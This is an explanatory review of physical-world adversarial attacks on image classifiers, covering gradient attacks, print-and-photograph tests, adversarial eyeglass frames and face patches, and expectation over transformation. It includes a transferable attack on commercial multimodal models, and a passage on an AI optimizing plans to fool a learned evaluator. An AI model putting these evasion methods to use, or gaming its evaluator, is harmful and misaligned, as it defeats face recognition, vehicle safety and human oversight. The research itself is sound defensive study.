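# Physical-world adversarial attacks and the robustness requirement they impose

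## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and the camera in between

A physical-world adversarial attack is an attempt to make a computer-vision model produce a wrong output by changing something in the scene, such as the surface of a road sign or the frame of a pair of glasses. The change must still cause the error after a camera captures it, because the attacker does not alter the model or the image file directly.

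Research on physical-world attacks grew out of work on purely digital ones. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) recounts how Christian Szegedy and co-workers took photographs that a good image classifier labelled correctly, altered the pixels by amounts a person typically cannot see, and got different labels. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, but definitions differ on whether the input must still resemble a valid one to a human. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) requires this, while Gilmer and colleagues require only that somebody altered or built the input on purpose to make the model get it wrong. The broader definition suits physical attacks better, because people can easily tell a stop sign with tape on it from a clean one.

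In early studies of attacks on neural networks, the attacker could give the model an image file directly. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) instead printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone, and gave the photos to the classifier, which still got a large fraction of them wrong.

### What a classifier computes, and how to turn it around

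An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns a probability for each label in a fixed set. The numbers are the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 values, which can be scaled to run from 0 to 1. Many of the experiments in this field use the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Inception v3, the network used most often in the early work, gives the correct label the highest probability on 78.0% of ImageNet's test pictures.

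Training sets the millions of adjustable weights that an image classifier uses to turn its input into an output. It measures the model's error with a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Backpropagation then computes the gradient, a list of how fast the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

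Nothing restricts the calculation to weights. Hold them fixed, differentiate with respect to the pixels, and the result is 150,528 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one brightness value rises. For an attacker this is a set of directions. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into a one-line recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

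x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, J the loss and ε a small number. Every pixel value moves by exactly ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Computing the change requires one pass of backpropagation. In the best-known example, the network GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda", then labelled it "gibbon" with high confidence after each pixel value changed by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

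Goodfellow and colleagues explained the large effect of such small changes mostly by addition. Suppose a model multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. If there are n values and the weights have average size m, pushing every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·m·n. With ε and m both at 0.01 and n at 150,528, the shift is about 15. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and if all the weights have that size, the typical shift is about 0.04. On a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the method with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though people could still read the digits. The method also works on deep networks, but these are not linear, so the explanation is only approximate for them. Wiyatno and colleagues class it among the early explanations.

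Kurakin and colleagues replaced the single large step with many small ones, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping any pixel value that had moved more than ε from the original. With pixel values from 0 to 255 and ε at 16, they took 20 steps of one unit each. This fooled the classifier more often at small ε than the single step did, and it damaged the picture less.

### The standard problem

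Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, write down the form that most later work starts from:

maximize log P(target | x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ < ε and every value of x′ between 0 and 1.

The attacker searches all legal images close to x for the one to which the model assigns the highest probability of the attacker's chosen label. The double bars stand for a norm, which reduces a list of changes to a single size. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the images within that budget form a "ball" around x.

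Researchers mostly use two norms to measure how much an attacker has changed an image. Suppose an image has three grey pixels, (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), and the attacker changes them to (0.53, 0.16, 0.80). The changes are 0.03, −0.04 and 0. The L-infinity norm is the largest change in absolute value, here 0.04. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The choice of norm matters more for larger images. An L-infinity budget of 0.04 lets the attacker change every value by that much, and over 150,528 values this adds up to an L2 distance of about 15.5. Completely repainting a few pixels instead gives a large L-infinity norm but possibly a modest L2 norm. Wearing patterned glasses to fool face recognition is roughly this kind of attack, and Kurakin and colleagues note, when comparing it with their own, that it makes large changes to few pixels.

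The problem as stated describes a targeted attack, which succeeds only if the model outputs one chosen wrong label, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack may succeed just by making the model confuse one breed of sled dog with another. Kurakin and colleagues found such errors uninteresting, so they targeted the label to which the model assigned the lowest probability, which produces errors more like mistaking a dog for an airplane.

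To follow a gradient, an attacker needs access to it. An attack that uses the model's weights and gradients is called white-box. A black-box attack uses neither, though the attacker may still be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, add a grey-box case for attackers with partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. Most of the classic physical experiments are white-box. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, defend this choice by arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a close copy of a car's model, and that defenders should know what a powerful attacker can do.

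Keeping a model's weights secret protects it less than one might hope, because an adversarial image built to fool one model often fools another. For *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), Jia, Qin and colleagues used five openly available vision models to nudge each of 1,000 photographs towards an unrelated target picture, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. In August 2026 they gave the altered images to five commercial models and asked for descriptions. The attack succeeded on 66.7% of images on average, ranging from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The standard for success was fairly loose, since another language model only had to rate the description at least 0.5, on a scale up to 1, for similarity to a description of the target picture. Even so, the attacks were targeted and made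 without access to the commercial models' weights.

Ordinary classifiers also remain vulnerable, even when trained to resist attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 30 ImageNet models that RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists as trained to resist L-infinity changes of up to 4/255. The most robust model classifies 78.80% of unaltered test pictures correctly, and 62.12% under a standard set of attacks. The best classifier without such training reaches 91.0% on unaltered pictures. RobustBench's newest entry dates from 2024, so better models may exist that it does not list. On these numbers, an input-space attacker, who can set every pixel the model receives, still often succeeds with changes that most people would not notice.

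### Putting the camera in

A physical attacker can change only things in the world. If a is what the attacker does there, t is the viewing condition (camera position, lighting and background), and r is the process that turns a scene into pixels, then the model receives r(a, t). An input-space attacker chooses the image directly, whereas a physical attacker chooses only a and does not control t.

Other papers write the same composition in different notation. *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) uses a computer-graphics renderer as r and attacks the renderer and classifier as one function, f[r(X)], where X describes a three-dimensional scene. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a survey with the same title as the paper by Kurakin and colleagues, splits the process into two steps that both lose information: manufacturing,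 in which a printer or projector gives a computed pattern physical form, and re-sampling, in which a camera turns the result back into numbers under particular conditions.

The feasible set contains every change a that a given attacker can make. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "action space" for a similar idea and complain that researchers seldom spell it out. The set depends on the attacker's resources, since someone with a roll of tape at a road junction can do less than a clothing manufacturer. It also depends on whether the attacker must alter one particular stop sign or may bring along any object that looks innocent. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, lists patterns on garments, textures projected onto traffic signs and patches disguised as road stains. It also lists an attack that intercepts the camera's data before the operating system processes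 it. This last attack works in input space, even if the victim is a robot in the street, because nothing in the scene has to change.

Eykholt and colleagues, who put stickers on stop signs, give a good account of the limits on a physical attack. A digital attack spreads its changes over the whole picture, but a physical attacker can't repaint the background behind a road sign, which also shifts as the car approaches. Nor can the attacker control colours exactly, because the optimization may return a colour that no printer can make, and printers reproduce even the possible ones with some error. Athalye and colleagues had the same problem with full-colour 3D printing, where the colours varied from one print to the next.

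The camera's sensor may also fail to register very small changes. Jia and colleagues roughly approximated this effect digitally when they passed some of their images through a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. The attack's average success rate on six commercial models fell from 85.5% to 60.5%, perhaps a smaller drop than one would expect for such small changes.

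Unlike a digital image, which has a single viewpoint, an adversarial road sign also has to fool the model from every distance and angle at which a passing car photographs it. Attackers can prepare for this by optimizing one object to fool the model on average over many simulated views, a method that Athalye and colleagues named expectation over transformation (EOT).

In a physical scene, the attacker also loses the ability to change each pixel independently, which the addition argument above depends on. Turning up one lamp brightens thousands of pixels together. In one of the set-ups of Zeng and colleagues, the attacker controlled 14 numbers: five for the lighting and three each for the object's colour, position and rotation. That is far less room than the 150,528 separate values in input space allow, although a printed pattern restores a good deal of the lost freedom.

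In exchange, the attacker can make visible changes. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) notes that physical attacks typically need large or even unrestricted changes, and Wang and colleagues describe the working standard as "perceptible but not conspicuous". Eykholt and colleagues made their stickers look like graffiti, on the theory that drivers ignore graffiti. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that security research should ever have required changes to be invisible. Their example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The audience will put up with odd cropping and a thick border, so the pirate has no reason to keep the changes small.

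The feasible set probably excludes most of the norm ball, since few of the pixel-by-pixel adjustments it allows correspond to anything one could do to a real object. But the feasible set also contains images far outside the ball. A black sticker on a white part of a sign can change a pixel by nearly its full range, which is about 64 times a budget of 4/255. A classifier that withstood every change within that budget would therefore not be guaranteed to withstand the sticker.

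A perturbation budget is also hard to measure in the physical world. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018) proposes measuring the change in the scene's physical parameters, such as lighting, rather than in its pixels. Zeng and colleagues considered a similar measure but noted that the parameters have different units and ranges, and that no obvious threshold covers both a shift in position and a change of colour. They kept the limit on the pixels of the final image, which at least let them compare physical attacks with pixel attacks on equal terms.

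Two questions remain. How far do printing, viewpoint, lighting and the attacker's limited reach shrink the set of inputs that fool a classifier? And how well can an attacker still find such inputs? Because the attacker needs only one object that works, the set could shrink enormously and a gradient search could still find such an object in a few hours.

These questions also matter outside security. Gilmer and colleagues treat adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target for optimization. An AI makes a learned evaluator (a model trained to score outcomes or plans) such a target when it searches for plans that the evaluator will score highly. Like a physical-world attacker, the AI may be able to influence the evaluator's input only by acting in the world.

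## Which perturbations survive printing and photographing

When someone prints a picture and photographs the print, the printer shifts colours, the lens blurs neighbouring pixels together, and the sensor adds noise. A dog in the picture still looks like a dog afterwards, but changes an attacker has made to the picture may not survive. Whether they do depends largely on how the attacker made them.

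### An office printer and a phone camera

Kurakin and colleagues measured which perturbations survive using an office printer and a phone. Each printed sheet held clean and altered images side by side, with a QR code in each corner. Software located the codes, corrected the perspective and cropped each picture back to a square of its original size, ready for Inception v3. They discarded any photo in which the software missed a code, which never removed more than 10% of the images in an experiment. They worked in normal indoor light with the phone pointed roughly straight at the page. They otherwise deliberately left lighting, angle and distance uncontrolled, because such variation might break an attack, and they did nothing to help the attacks survive.

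Each condition used 102 images and one of three attacks: the fast gradient sign method ("fast"), its many-step version ("basic iterative"), and the many-step version aimed at the least probable label ("least likely class").

To compare them, Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate, the share of working adversarial images that stop working after a transformation T:

d = (images labelled correctly when clean, wrongly when altered, and correctly again after T) / (images labelled correctly when clean and wrongly when altered)

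Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 clean images correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 50 of those 80. If 10 of the 50 are labeled correctly again after being printed and photographed, the destruction rate is 10/50, or 20%. The calculation excludes the 20 images the classifier got wrong without the attack and the 30 on which the attack failed before printing. Any wrong label counts as survival, even for the least likely class attack, so the rate does not measure how often the photos received the label the attacker chose.

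The table below shows the results with ε at 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. The last column covers a separate set of images, chosen because the attack had already worked on them with high confidence.

| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photos of them | Destruction rate | Destruction rate, confident attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
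| Least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

The fast attack was almost as effective after photographing. One in eight of its successful images stopped fooling the classifier, but accuracy barely changed because the photos also caused new errors. Even on clean images, photographing reduced accuracy from 85.3% to 79.8%.

The least likely class attack was by far the strongest on digital files but the weakest after printing and photographing. Compared with clean images, it cut accuracy by 78 percentage points before printing and by 11 points in the photos. At ε = 4, the difference in the photos was only one point, with 76.8% accuracy on clean images and 75.8% on altered ones. The fast attack also survived less often at small ε, and its destruction rate rose from 12.5% at ε = 16 to 61.1% at ε = 2.

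### Why the stronger attack is more fragile

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtler changes, which the camera is more likely to destroy. An iterative method recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can adjust each pixel to fit all the others, and it changes some pixels by much less than the budget allows. The resulting pattern fools the network very reliably, but probably only while thousands of small changes keep their exact relation to each other. Blurring disrupts that relation by averaging each pixel with its neighbours. The fast method takes a single coarse step in roughly the right direction, so its perturbation depends less on that relation.

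A second experiment, which applied simulated distortions to 1,000 images, fits this explanation. Changing brightness or contrast shifts all the pixels together and leaves the fine pattern in place. These changes had destruction rates under 5% for the fast and basic iterative attacks, and under 20% for the least likely class attack. Blur, noise and JPEG compression damage fine detail, and their destruction rates for the iterative attacks reached 80% to 90%.

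For the confident attacks in the table's last column, Kurakin and colleagues kept only images that the network labelled correctly when clean and wrongly when altered, with a probability of at least 0.8 for the wrong label. The fast attack survived better under this selection, but both iterative attacks survived worse, which is more surprising because such a margin would be expected to help. The same split appeared at all four budgets tested, from 2 to 16. With about 100 images per condition, a single comparison could be luck, but all twelve comparisons fit this pattern, which is hard to attribute to chance.

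"Adversarial examples in the physical world" argues that iterative methods often reach very high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations" of pixel values, which the camera then breaks. An attacker who picks the most confident results is therefore picking the images that depend most on exact pixel values, so confidence on the digital file is a poor guide to whether an image will still fool the classifier when photographed.

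Some small changes can survive the camera. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the print-and-photograph experiment with a newer network, ResNet-50, and put the real printer and phone inside the optimization. They could not compute gradients through the printer, so at every step they printed the current image, photographed it and computed the loss on the photo. They then applied the resulting gradient to the file as though printing had changed nothing. This approximation is crude, but brightening a pixel in the file does brighten the matching spot in the photo, and the attack uses only the sign of the gradient.

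The experiment used six images, five of which the network labelled correctly when clean. After an ordinary 12-step attack with a budget of 4/255, the network labelled none of the six files correctly, but it still labelled three of the six photos correctly. When the attack was run with the printer in the loop, the network got none of the photos right but three of the files, so an image can fool the network through a camera without fooling it directly. Six images, one printer and one phone are too few to estimate a success rate, but the results show that very small changes can survive printing and photographing if the attacker selects them for survival, at least when the attacker can test them on the same equipment.

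### Eyeglass frames designed for the printer

At about the same time as Kurakin and colleagues' work, *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) presented attacks on face recognition that were designed to survive printing and photographing. In face recognition, an untargeted attack amounts to dodging, where the system mistakes the wearer for any other person, and a targeted attack amounts to impersonating a particular person.

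Researchers first tested attacks on digital images, where they could change any pixel on the face. Every attempt succeeded, with an average change of 1.7 per pixel. But when they printed a perturbation and scanned it back in, the average error per pixel was 22.9, more than 13 times as large. They concluded that such an attack was very unlikely to work on a real face.

A perturbation can survive a printing error larger than itself, because error unrelated to the gradient mostly cancels out, as random noise does. Comparing their sizes alone therefore makes survival look slightly less likely than it is. Kurakin and colleagues' fast attack at ε = 2 still lowered accuracy on photos from 65.7% to 54.5%. However, nobody can repaint a whole face to within two brightness levels, and Sharif and colleagues changed the attack in several ways.

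One approach confined the perturbation to a pair of eyeglass frames and allowed changes of any size there. The frames cover about 6.5% of a 224-by-224 picture, or roughly 3,300 pixels. Because people commonly wear glasses, the attacker also has an innocent explanation for wearing them.

An attack confined to an area as small as eyeglass frames needs large changes. In a follow-up paper, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) limited each change on the frames to 0.12 of the full brightness range. Even on digital files, without a camera, impersonation then succeeded only 3% to 13% of the time, compared with 88% to 100% without the limit.

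The second change was to optimize one pattern over many photos of the wearer, so that it would not depend on a single pose or expression. Because glasses slip, the search also shifted the eyeglass frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees at each step. This idea was later generalized as expectation over transformation.

Two penalties deal with the camera and the printer. Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

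TV(r) = Σᵢⱼ √((rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

Here r is the pattern, and i and j give a pixel's row and column. A pixel of brightness 0.5 whose lower neighbour is 0.8 and whose right neighbour is 0.9 contributes √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 to the sum, while an area of uniform colour contributes nothing. Penalizing this sum pushes the search towards smooth patches of colour and away from pixel-sized speckle, which a camera can't capture.

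The non-printability score does the same job for colour. For a pixel of colour p̂ and a set P of colours that the printer can produce, it is the product of the distances from p̂ to each of them:

NPS(p̂) = ∏ |p̂ − p|, over all p in P

If a pixel matches any printable colour, one of the distances is zero, so their product, the pixel's score, is also zero. If the only printable colours are two greys, 0.2 and 0.7, a pixel at 0.7 scores 0, one at 0.5 scores 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and one at 1.0 scores 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The score of a whole pattern is the sum of its pixels' scores. To find P, the set of printable colours, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette covering a fifth of the possible colours, photographed it, and reduced the 10,000 or more colours in the photograph to 30.

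For impersonation, the search then minimizes

Σ loss(f(x + r), target) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r),

where the sum runs over the photos x of the wearer, f is the network, and κ₁ and κ₂ (0.15 and 0.25) set the weight of the penalties. For dodging, the search instead raises the loss on the wearer's own label. Printers also reproduce the colours in their range inaccurately, so a final step replaced each colour in the file with whichever one came out closest to the intended colour on paper. A full search took up to about 4.4 hours on a laptop, and printing a pair of frames cost about 22 cents.

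### From files to faces

When added digitally to image files, the eyeglass frames prevented correct recognition in every attempt and caused the wearer to be recognized as a randomly chosen target in 92% to 100% of attempts. For the physical test, three of the researchers glued printed frames onto real glasses and faced a camera. The team had trained one network to recognize ten people and another to recognize 143, and both groups included the three wearers.

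Dodging worked on 80% to 100% of the photos, depending on the wearer and network. Impersonation varied much more. Across six pairings of wearer and target, the success rates were 100%, 100%, 88%, 88%, 16% and 16%. If the system accepted a match only above a confidence threshold chosen to balance security and convenience, the last four fell to 75%, 48%, 0% and 0%. The 80% figure for dodging required larger frames that covered 10% of the picture. With the standard frames, none of that wearer's photos fooled the ten-person network, perhaps because he was the only person in its training photos who wore glasses.

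The test conditions favored the attack, since the three wearers stood at a fixed distance in a windowless room, kept a neutral expression, moved their heads only slightly, and had full access to the networks. When the group retested the method in 2019 with wider head movements and additional networks, average success fell to 67% for dodging and 31% for impersonation. One wearer's dodging attempts failed in every video frame against three of the four networks.

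The same paper also describes a stronger attack, in which a second neural network learns to generate frames that resemble real designs and fool the recognizer. This raised the averages to 97% and 70%, although the wearers sometimes had to try several targets before finding one they could impersonate. The attack kept working in light from roughly that of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop, provided the training included a model of how lighting changes the printed colours. Without that model, one wearer's average dodging rate dropped from 88% to 40%.

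The 2019 data also give some idea of how much printability matters. In a statistical model of all the test images, which also accounted for head pose and lighting, the odds of success were about a third as high with the least printable colours as with the most printable.

### How much the penalties cost the attacker

Smoothness and printable colours rule out nearly all possible patterns. The best evidence of how much this hinders the attacker comes from near-infrared face recognition, which lights the face with infrared lamps and so works in the dark. Cohen and Sharif, in *Accessorize in the Dark*, adapted the eyeglass attack to these cameras. The cameras record a single brightness value per pixel, which makes printability simpler to score. When they recorded a printed grey scale, the values ranged only from 40 to 180, out of a possible 0 to 255. The printability score adds up how far each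 pixel falls outside that range.

Cohen and Sharif varied the weights of the two penalties and measured how often impersonation succeeded on image files. With no penalties, 92.2% of attempts succeeded. The heaviest weights they tried cut total variation (roughness) by 94% and the non-printability score (unprintable colour) by 72%, but 87.7% of attempts still succeeded.

On real faces, again with three wearers in one room, dodging succeeded on 93% to 100% of photos across six networks, and impersonation on 37% to 100%. The lowest impersonation rate came from the one network trained to resist patches, which was also the hardest to fool on digital files, at 53%. For one network, impersonation worked better on faces (100%) than on files (91%), but with three targets per network such differences mean little. Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for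 NIR Face Recognition Models*, later replaced the glasses with patches of transparent, infrared-absorbing ink that people nearby can't see. These patches had an average physical success rate of 82%, compared with 64% for the eyeglass method.

Limiting a pattern to printable colours may not weaken the attack. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed roof decals to hide vehicles from aerial cameras. They compared decals limited to colours measured from their own printer with decals that used a generic set of evenly spaced colours. In simulation, the printer's colours made the attack stronger against three of six segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image, and weaker against two of four object detectors.

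Distance does more damage to the pattern in this set-up. Each image pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of a two-metre decal, so a pattern of 256 by 256 cells shrinks to about 36 by 36 pixels, and detail finer than a pixel averages out. A test with printed decals detected no effect, but it was too small to rule out the 12% success rate predicted in simulation.

### Recent tests on people

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2025) describes a forehead patch made of soft grey blobs, designed using only the similarity scores returned by ArcFace, a widely used face recognizer. Applied digitally, the patch fooled ArcFace on 81% of image pairs from a standard face dataset. Allowing colour reduced this to 70%, and allowing left-right asymmetry reduced it to 65%, presumably because the search had more possibilities to cover. Ten people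 then wore the printed patch and walked towards a camera, indoors and outdoors, and ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames. A plain grey rectangle, applied digitally, fooled ArcFace only 2% of the time, so most of the effect probably comes from the pattern rather than from covering the forehead.

The attack worked less well in the largest of these tests. For *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues painted stripes and chevrons on the faces of 20 people and ran 1,120 photos of them through ten recognition models. In simulation, their best pattern had cut average accuracy to between 26% and 29%. Painted on real faces, it left accuracy at 80%, compared with 95% for a random pattern and 99.5% for bare skin. The larger conventional networks and the transformers mostly stayed above 90%.

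Some of that gap comes from the test photos and the design of the attack, and has little to do with paint or cameras. The photos were sharp, evenly lit and taken on the same day, which made the faces easier to recognize than those in the assorted celebrity pictures used in the simulation. The attack was also weaker by design than the eyeglasses, because one simple pattern had to work on every face and every model. The paint lowered the similarity between photos of the same person, but often not enough to fall below the threshold for a match. Several participants reported that their own phones, which probably use a stricter threshold, would not unlock until they had washed off the paint.

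## One object that fools a classifier from many viewpoints

In the print-and-photograph tests, the camera photographed the page from roughly the same distance each time. A car's camera photographs a road sign many times as the car approaches, and the sign grows and tilts in the frame. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) argued that this movement protects cars, because a perturbation that works from one distance usually fails from another. If the car classifies the sign by majority vote over recent frames, the few misclassified frames don't change the result.

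To test this, they photographed stop signs from a car, cropped 100 of the pictures to the sign, and attacked YOLO, an object detector (a network that draws a box around each object it finds and labels it). They used the fast gradient sign method, its many-step version, and a third attack that searches for a small change with the standard optimizer L-BFGS. The fast method could change each pixel value by up to 51 on the 0-to-255 scale, about three times the largest change that Kurakin and colleagues had tried. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to seeing a full-sized sign from a few metres away.

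| Sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| Fast | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Many-step | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |

At 0.5 metres, the many-step attack more than halved YOLO's detection rate. At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected altered signs about as often as unaltered ones, and the destruction rate was higher for all three attacks.

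The destruction rates are less reliable than they look. They cover only signs that the detector found before the attack, and YOLO found the sign in only 11 of the 100 unaltered cropped pictures, so by that formula each rate is based on at most 11 signs. At 1.5 metres YOLO also missed most signs, altered or not.

Lu and colleagues also found a case where perturbations worked better from farther away. They made a second set against a separate traffic-sign classifier. When they used the fast method, YOLO found 47% of the altered signs at 0.5 metres but only 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% of unaltered signs. The patterns were coarser, which probably made them easier to pick up from a distance. Each perturbation therefore has a range at which it works best, and that range depends on how the attacker made it.

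In a final test, the group fixed printed signs over a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely made a mistake. In the clearest error, it labelled one sign as a sports ball in two frames and correctly in all the others.

None of these attacks was designed to work across different distances, and Lu and colleagues limited their conclusion to existing methods. They asked whether anyone could build an example that works under most viewing conditions. They thought adversarial examples might turn out to be a curiosity if nobody could.

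### Optimizing for the average view

About a week later, Athalye (2017) responded in *Robust adversarial inputs*, agreeing that ordinary attacks are fragile but showing that more careful ones need not be. An ordinary attack had made Inception v3 label a photograph of a cat as a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the label "tabby cat". A second picture, designed to withstand changes of scale, kept its wrong label at every zoom level tested.

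The method is expectation over transformation (EOT). Instead of the target label's log probability on a single image, Athalye and colleagues maximize its average over a distribution T of transformations:

maximize E[log P(target | t(x′))], subject to E[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε

x is the original, x′ is the altered version, and t is one transformation drawn from T, such as a particular zoom and rotation. E is the average over all draws of t, and d measures how different the altered and original versions look after the same transformation. The limit applies to what the camera captures, so a change to a part of the object that few views show counts little toward it.

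For d, Athalye and colleagues convert both images to the LAB colour space and take the straight-line distance. In LAB, two colours that are equally far apart look about equally different to a person, which is not true of red, green and blue values. They also replace the hard limit with a penalty, which is easier to optimize:

maximize E[log P(target | t(x′))] − λ · E[‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂]

A larger λ gives a less visible change and a weaker attack.

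The attacker can't compute an average over infinitely many views, but can estimate its gradient from a few new views drawn at random at each step of the search. The estimate is noisy, but it is unbiased because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients.

An early version of the work showed why it matters to draw new random views at each optimization step. It tried to make a classifier mistake a cat for an oil filter at every zoom level from 1x to 5x, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05. An ordinary attack worked only at 1x. Optimizing over five fixed zoom levels (1x, 2x, 3x, 4x and 5x) produced an image that worked at those levels but failed between them. With new random zoom levels at each step, the attack worked across the whole range. An attacker who tests only a few fixed views can apparently produce a pattern that fits only those views.

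### Two pixels and three views

A small example shows why an attacker needs larger pixel changes to fool a classifier from more views. Suppose an object's surface has two grey pixels, and the attacker changes them by a and b. In the front view, the score of the attacker's label has gradient (3, −1), so it rises by 3a − b. In the side view, the gradient is (−2, 4), so the score rises by −2a + 4b. A gain of 2 flips the label in either view. The budget ε is the most that either pixel may change, in arbitrary units.

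To fool only the front view, the attacker raises a and lowers b by the full budget. This raises the front score by 3ε + ε = 4ε, so a budget of 0.5 is enough. But the same change, (0.5, −0.5), alters the side score by −1 − 2 = −3, which makes the side view harder to fool.

Fooling both views takes a budget of 1. Setting a = b = 1 gives 3 − 1 = 2 from the front and −2 + 4 = 2 from the side. No smaller budget works, because four times the front gain plus the side gain equals 10a. If both gains are at least 2, that sum is at least 10, so a is at least 1. Simply averaging the two gradients finds this solution. Their mean is (0.5, 1.5), and both entries are positive, so the attacker should raise both pixels.

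A third view, from the rear, has gradient (−3, 1). Its gain is −3a + b, the negative of the front gain, so any perturbation that raises one lowers the other. No perturbation can therefore fool all three views, whatever the budget.

Averaging the three gradients still gives a direction, about (−0.67, 1.33), so the attacker lowers a and raises b. With a budget of 0.5, the side view gains 3 and the rear view gains 2, while the front view loses 2. The attack succeeds in two of the three views with half the budget needed to fool the front and side together, but it always fails from the front.

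Real attacks are less constrained than this. An object's surface has thousands of pixels, and the front and rear views of a solid object show mostly different ones, so their gradients can't conflict on the pixels they don't share. EOT also averages log probabilities, which level off once the classifier is confidently fooled from a given view, so further optimization mainly changes the views that don't yet fool it. Gradients can still conflict wherever several views share the same patch of surface.

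### A turtle and a baseball

For a solid object, the attacker changes the texture, the flat picture that wraps around the shape, and a renderer turns it into an image. Athalye and colleagues made this step simple by keeping the shape fixed. Once they had drawn a camera position and a background, the rendered image was a linear function of the texture:

image = Mx + b

The list x contains the texture's colours. Each row of the matrix M gives the weight of each texture pixel in one image pixel, and b contains everything else in the image. If an image pixel falls midway between two texture pixels of brightness 0.4 and 0.6, its row has two entries of 0.5 and its value is 0.5. A background pixel has a row of zeros, so its value comes from b. Changes in lighting also fit the form Mx + b, since doubling a lamp's brightness doubles the entries of M. The attacker multiplies the classifier's gradient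 with respect to the image by the transpose of M to get the gradient with respect to the texture.

The attack covers only the views that T contains, so the ranges matter. Athalye and colleagues drew every value uniformly from these:

| Condition | Flat images | Printed objects |
|---|---|---|
| Size or distance | scale 0.9 to 1.4 | camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Rotation | up to 22.5° either way | any |
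| Position | anywhere within the frame | shifts up to 0.05 |
| Brightness, added | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Brightness, multiplied | – | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Error in each colour channel, added | – | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Error in each colour channel, multiplied | – | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Background | – | one plain colour, dark grey to white |

The colour rows represent the printer's colour error. Sharif and colleagues measured which colours their printer produced and corrected for them. That approach works badly if the same file prints differently each time, as it did with the 3D printer, so Athalye and colleagues treated the error as another random transformation under which the texture had to remain adversarial. They expect that a better printer, or a finer model of its colours, would have allowed smaller changes to the texture.

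"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" measured success by adversariality, the share of views in which the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen label. Mean adversariality was 96.4% for 1,000 flat photographs, each with a random target label. It was 83.4% for 200 simulated 3D objects, which were tested under changes of distance, position, rotation and background, but not under changes of lighting or printing errors.

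The group then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball in colour and took 100 photographs of each. Inception v3 labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59%. The photographs showed the objects from all sides, whereas the eyeglass wearers had made only small head movements.

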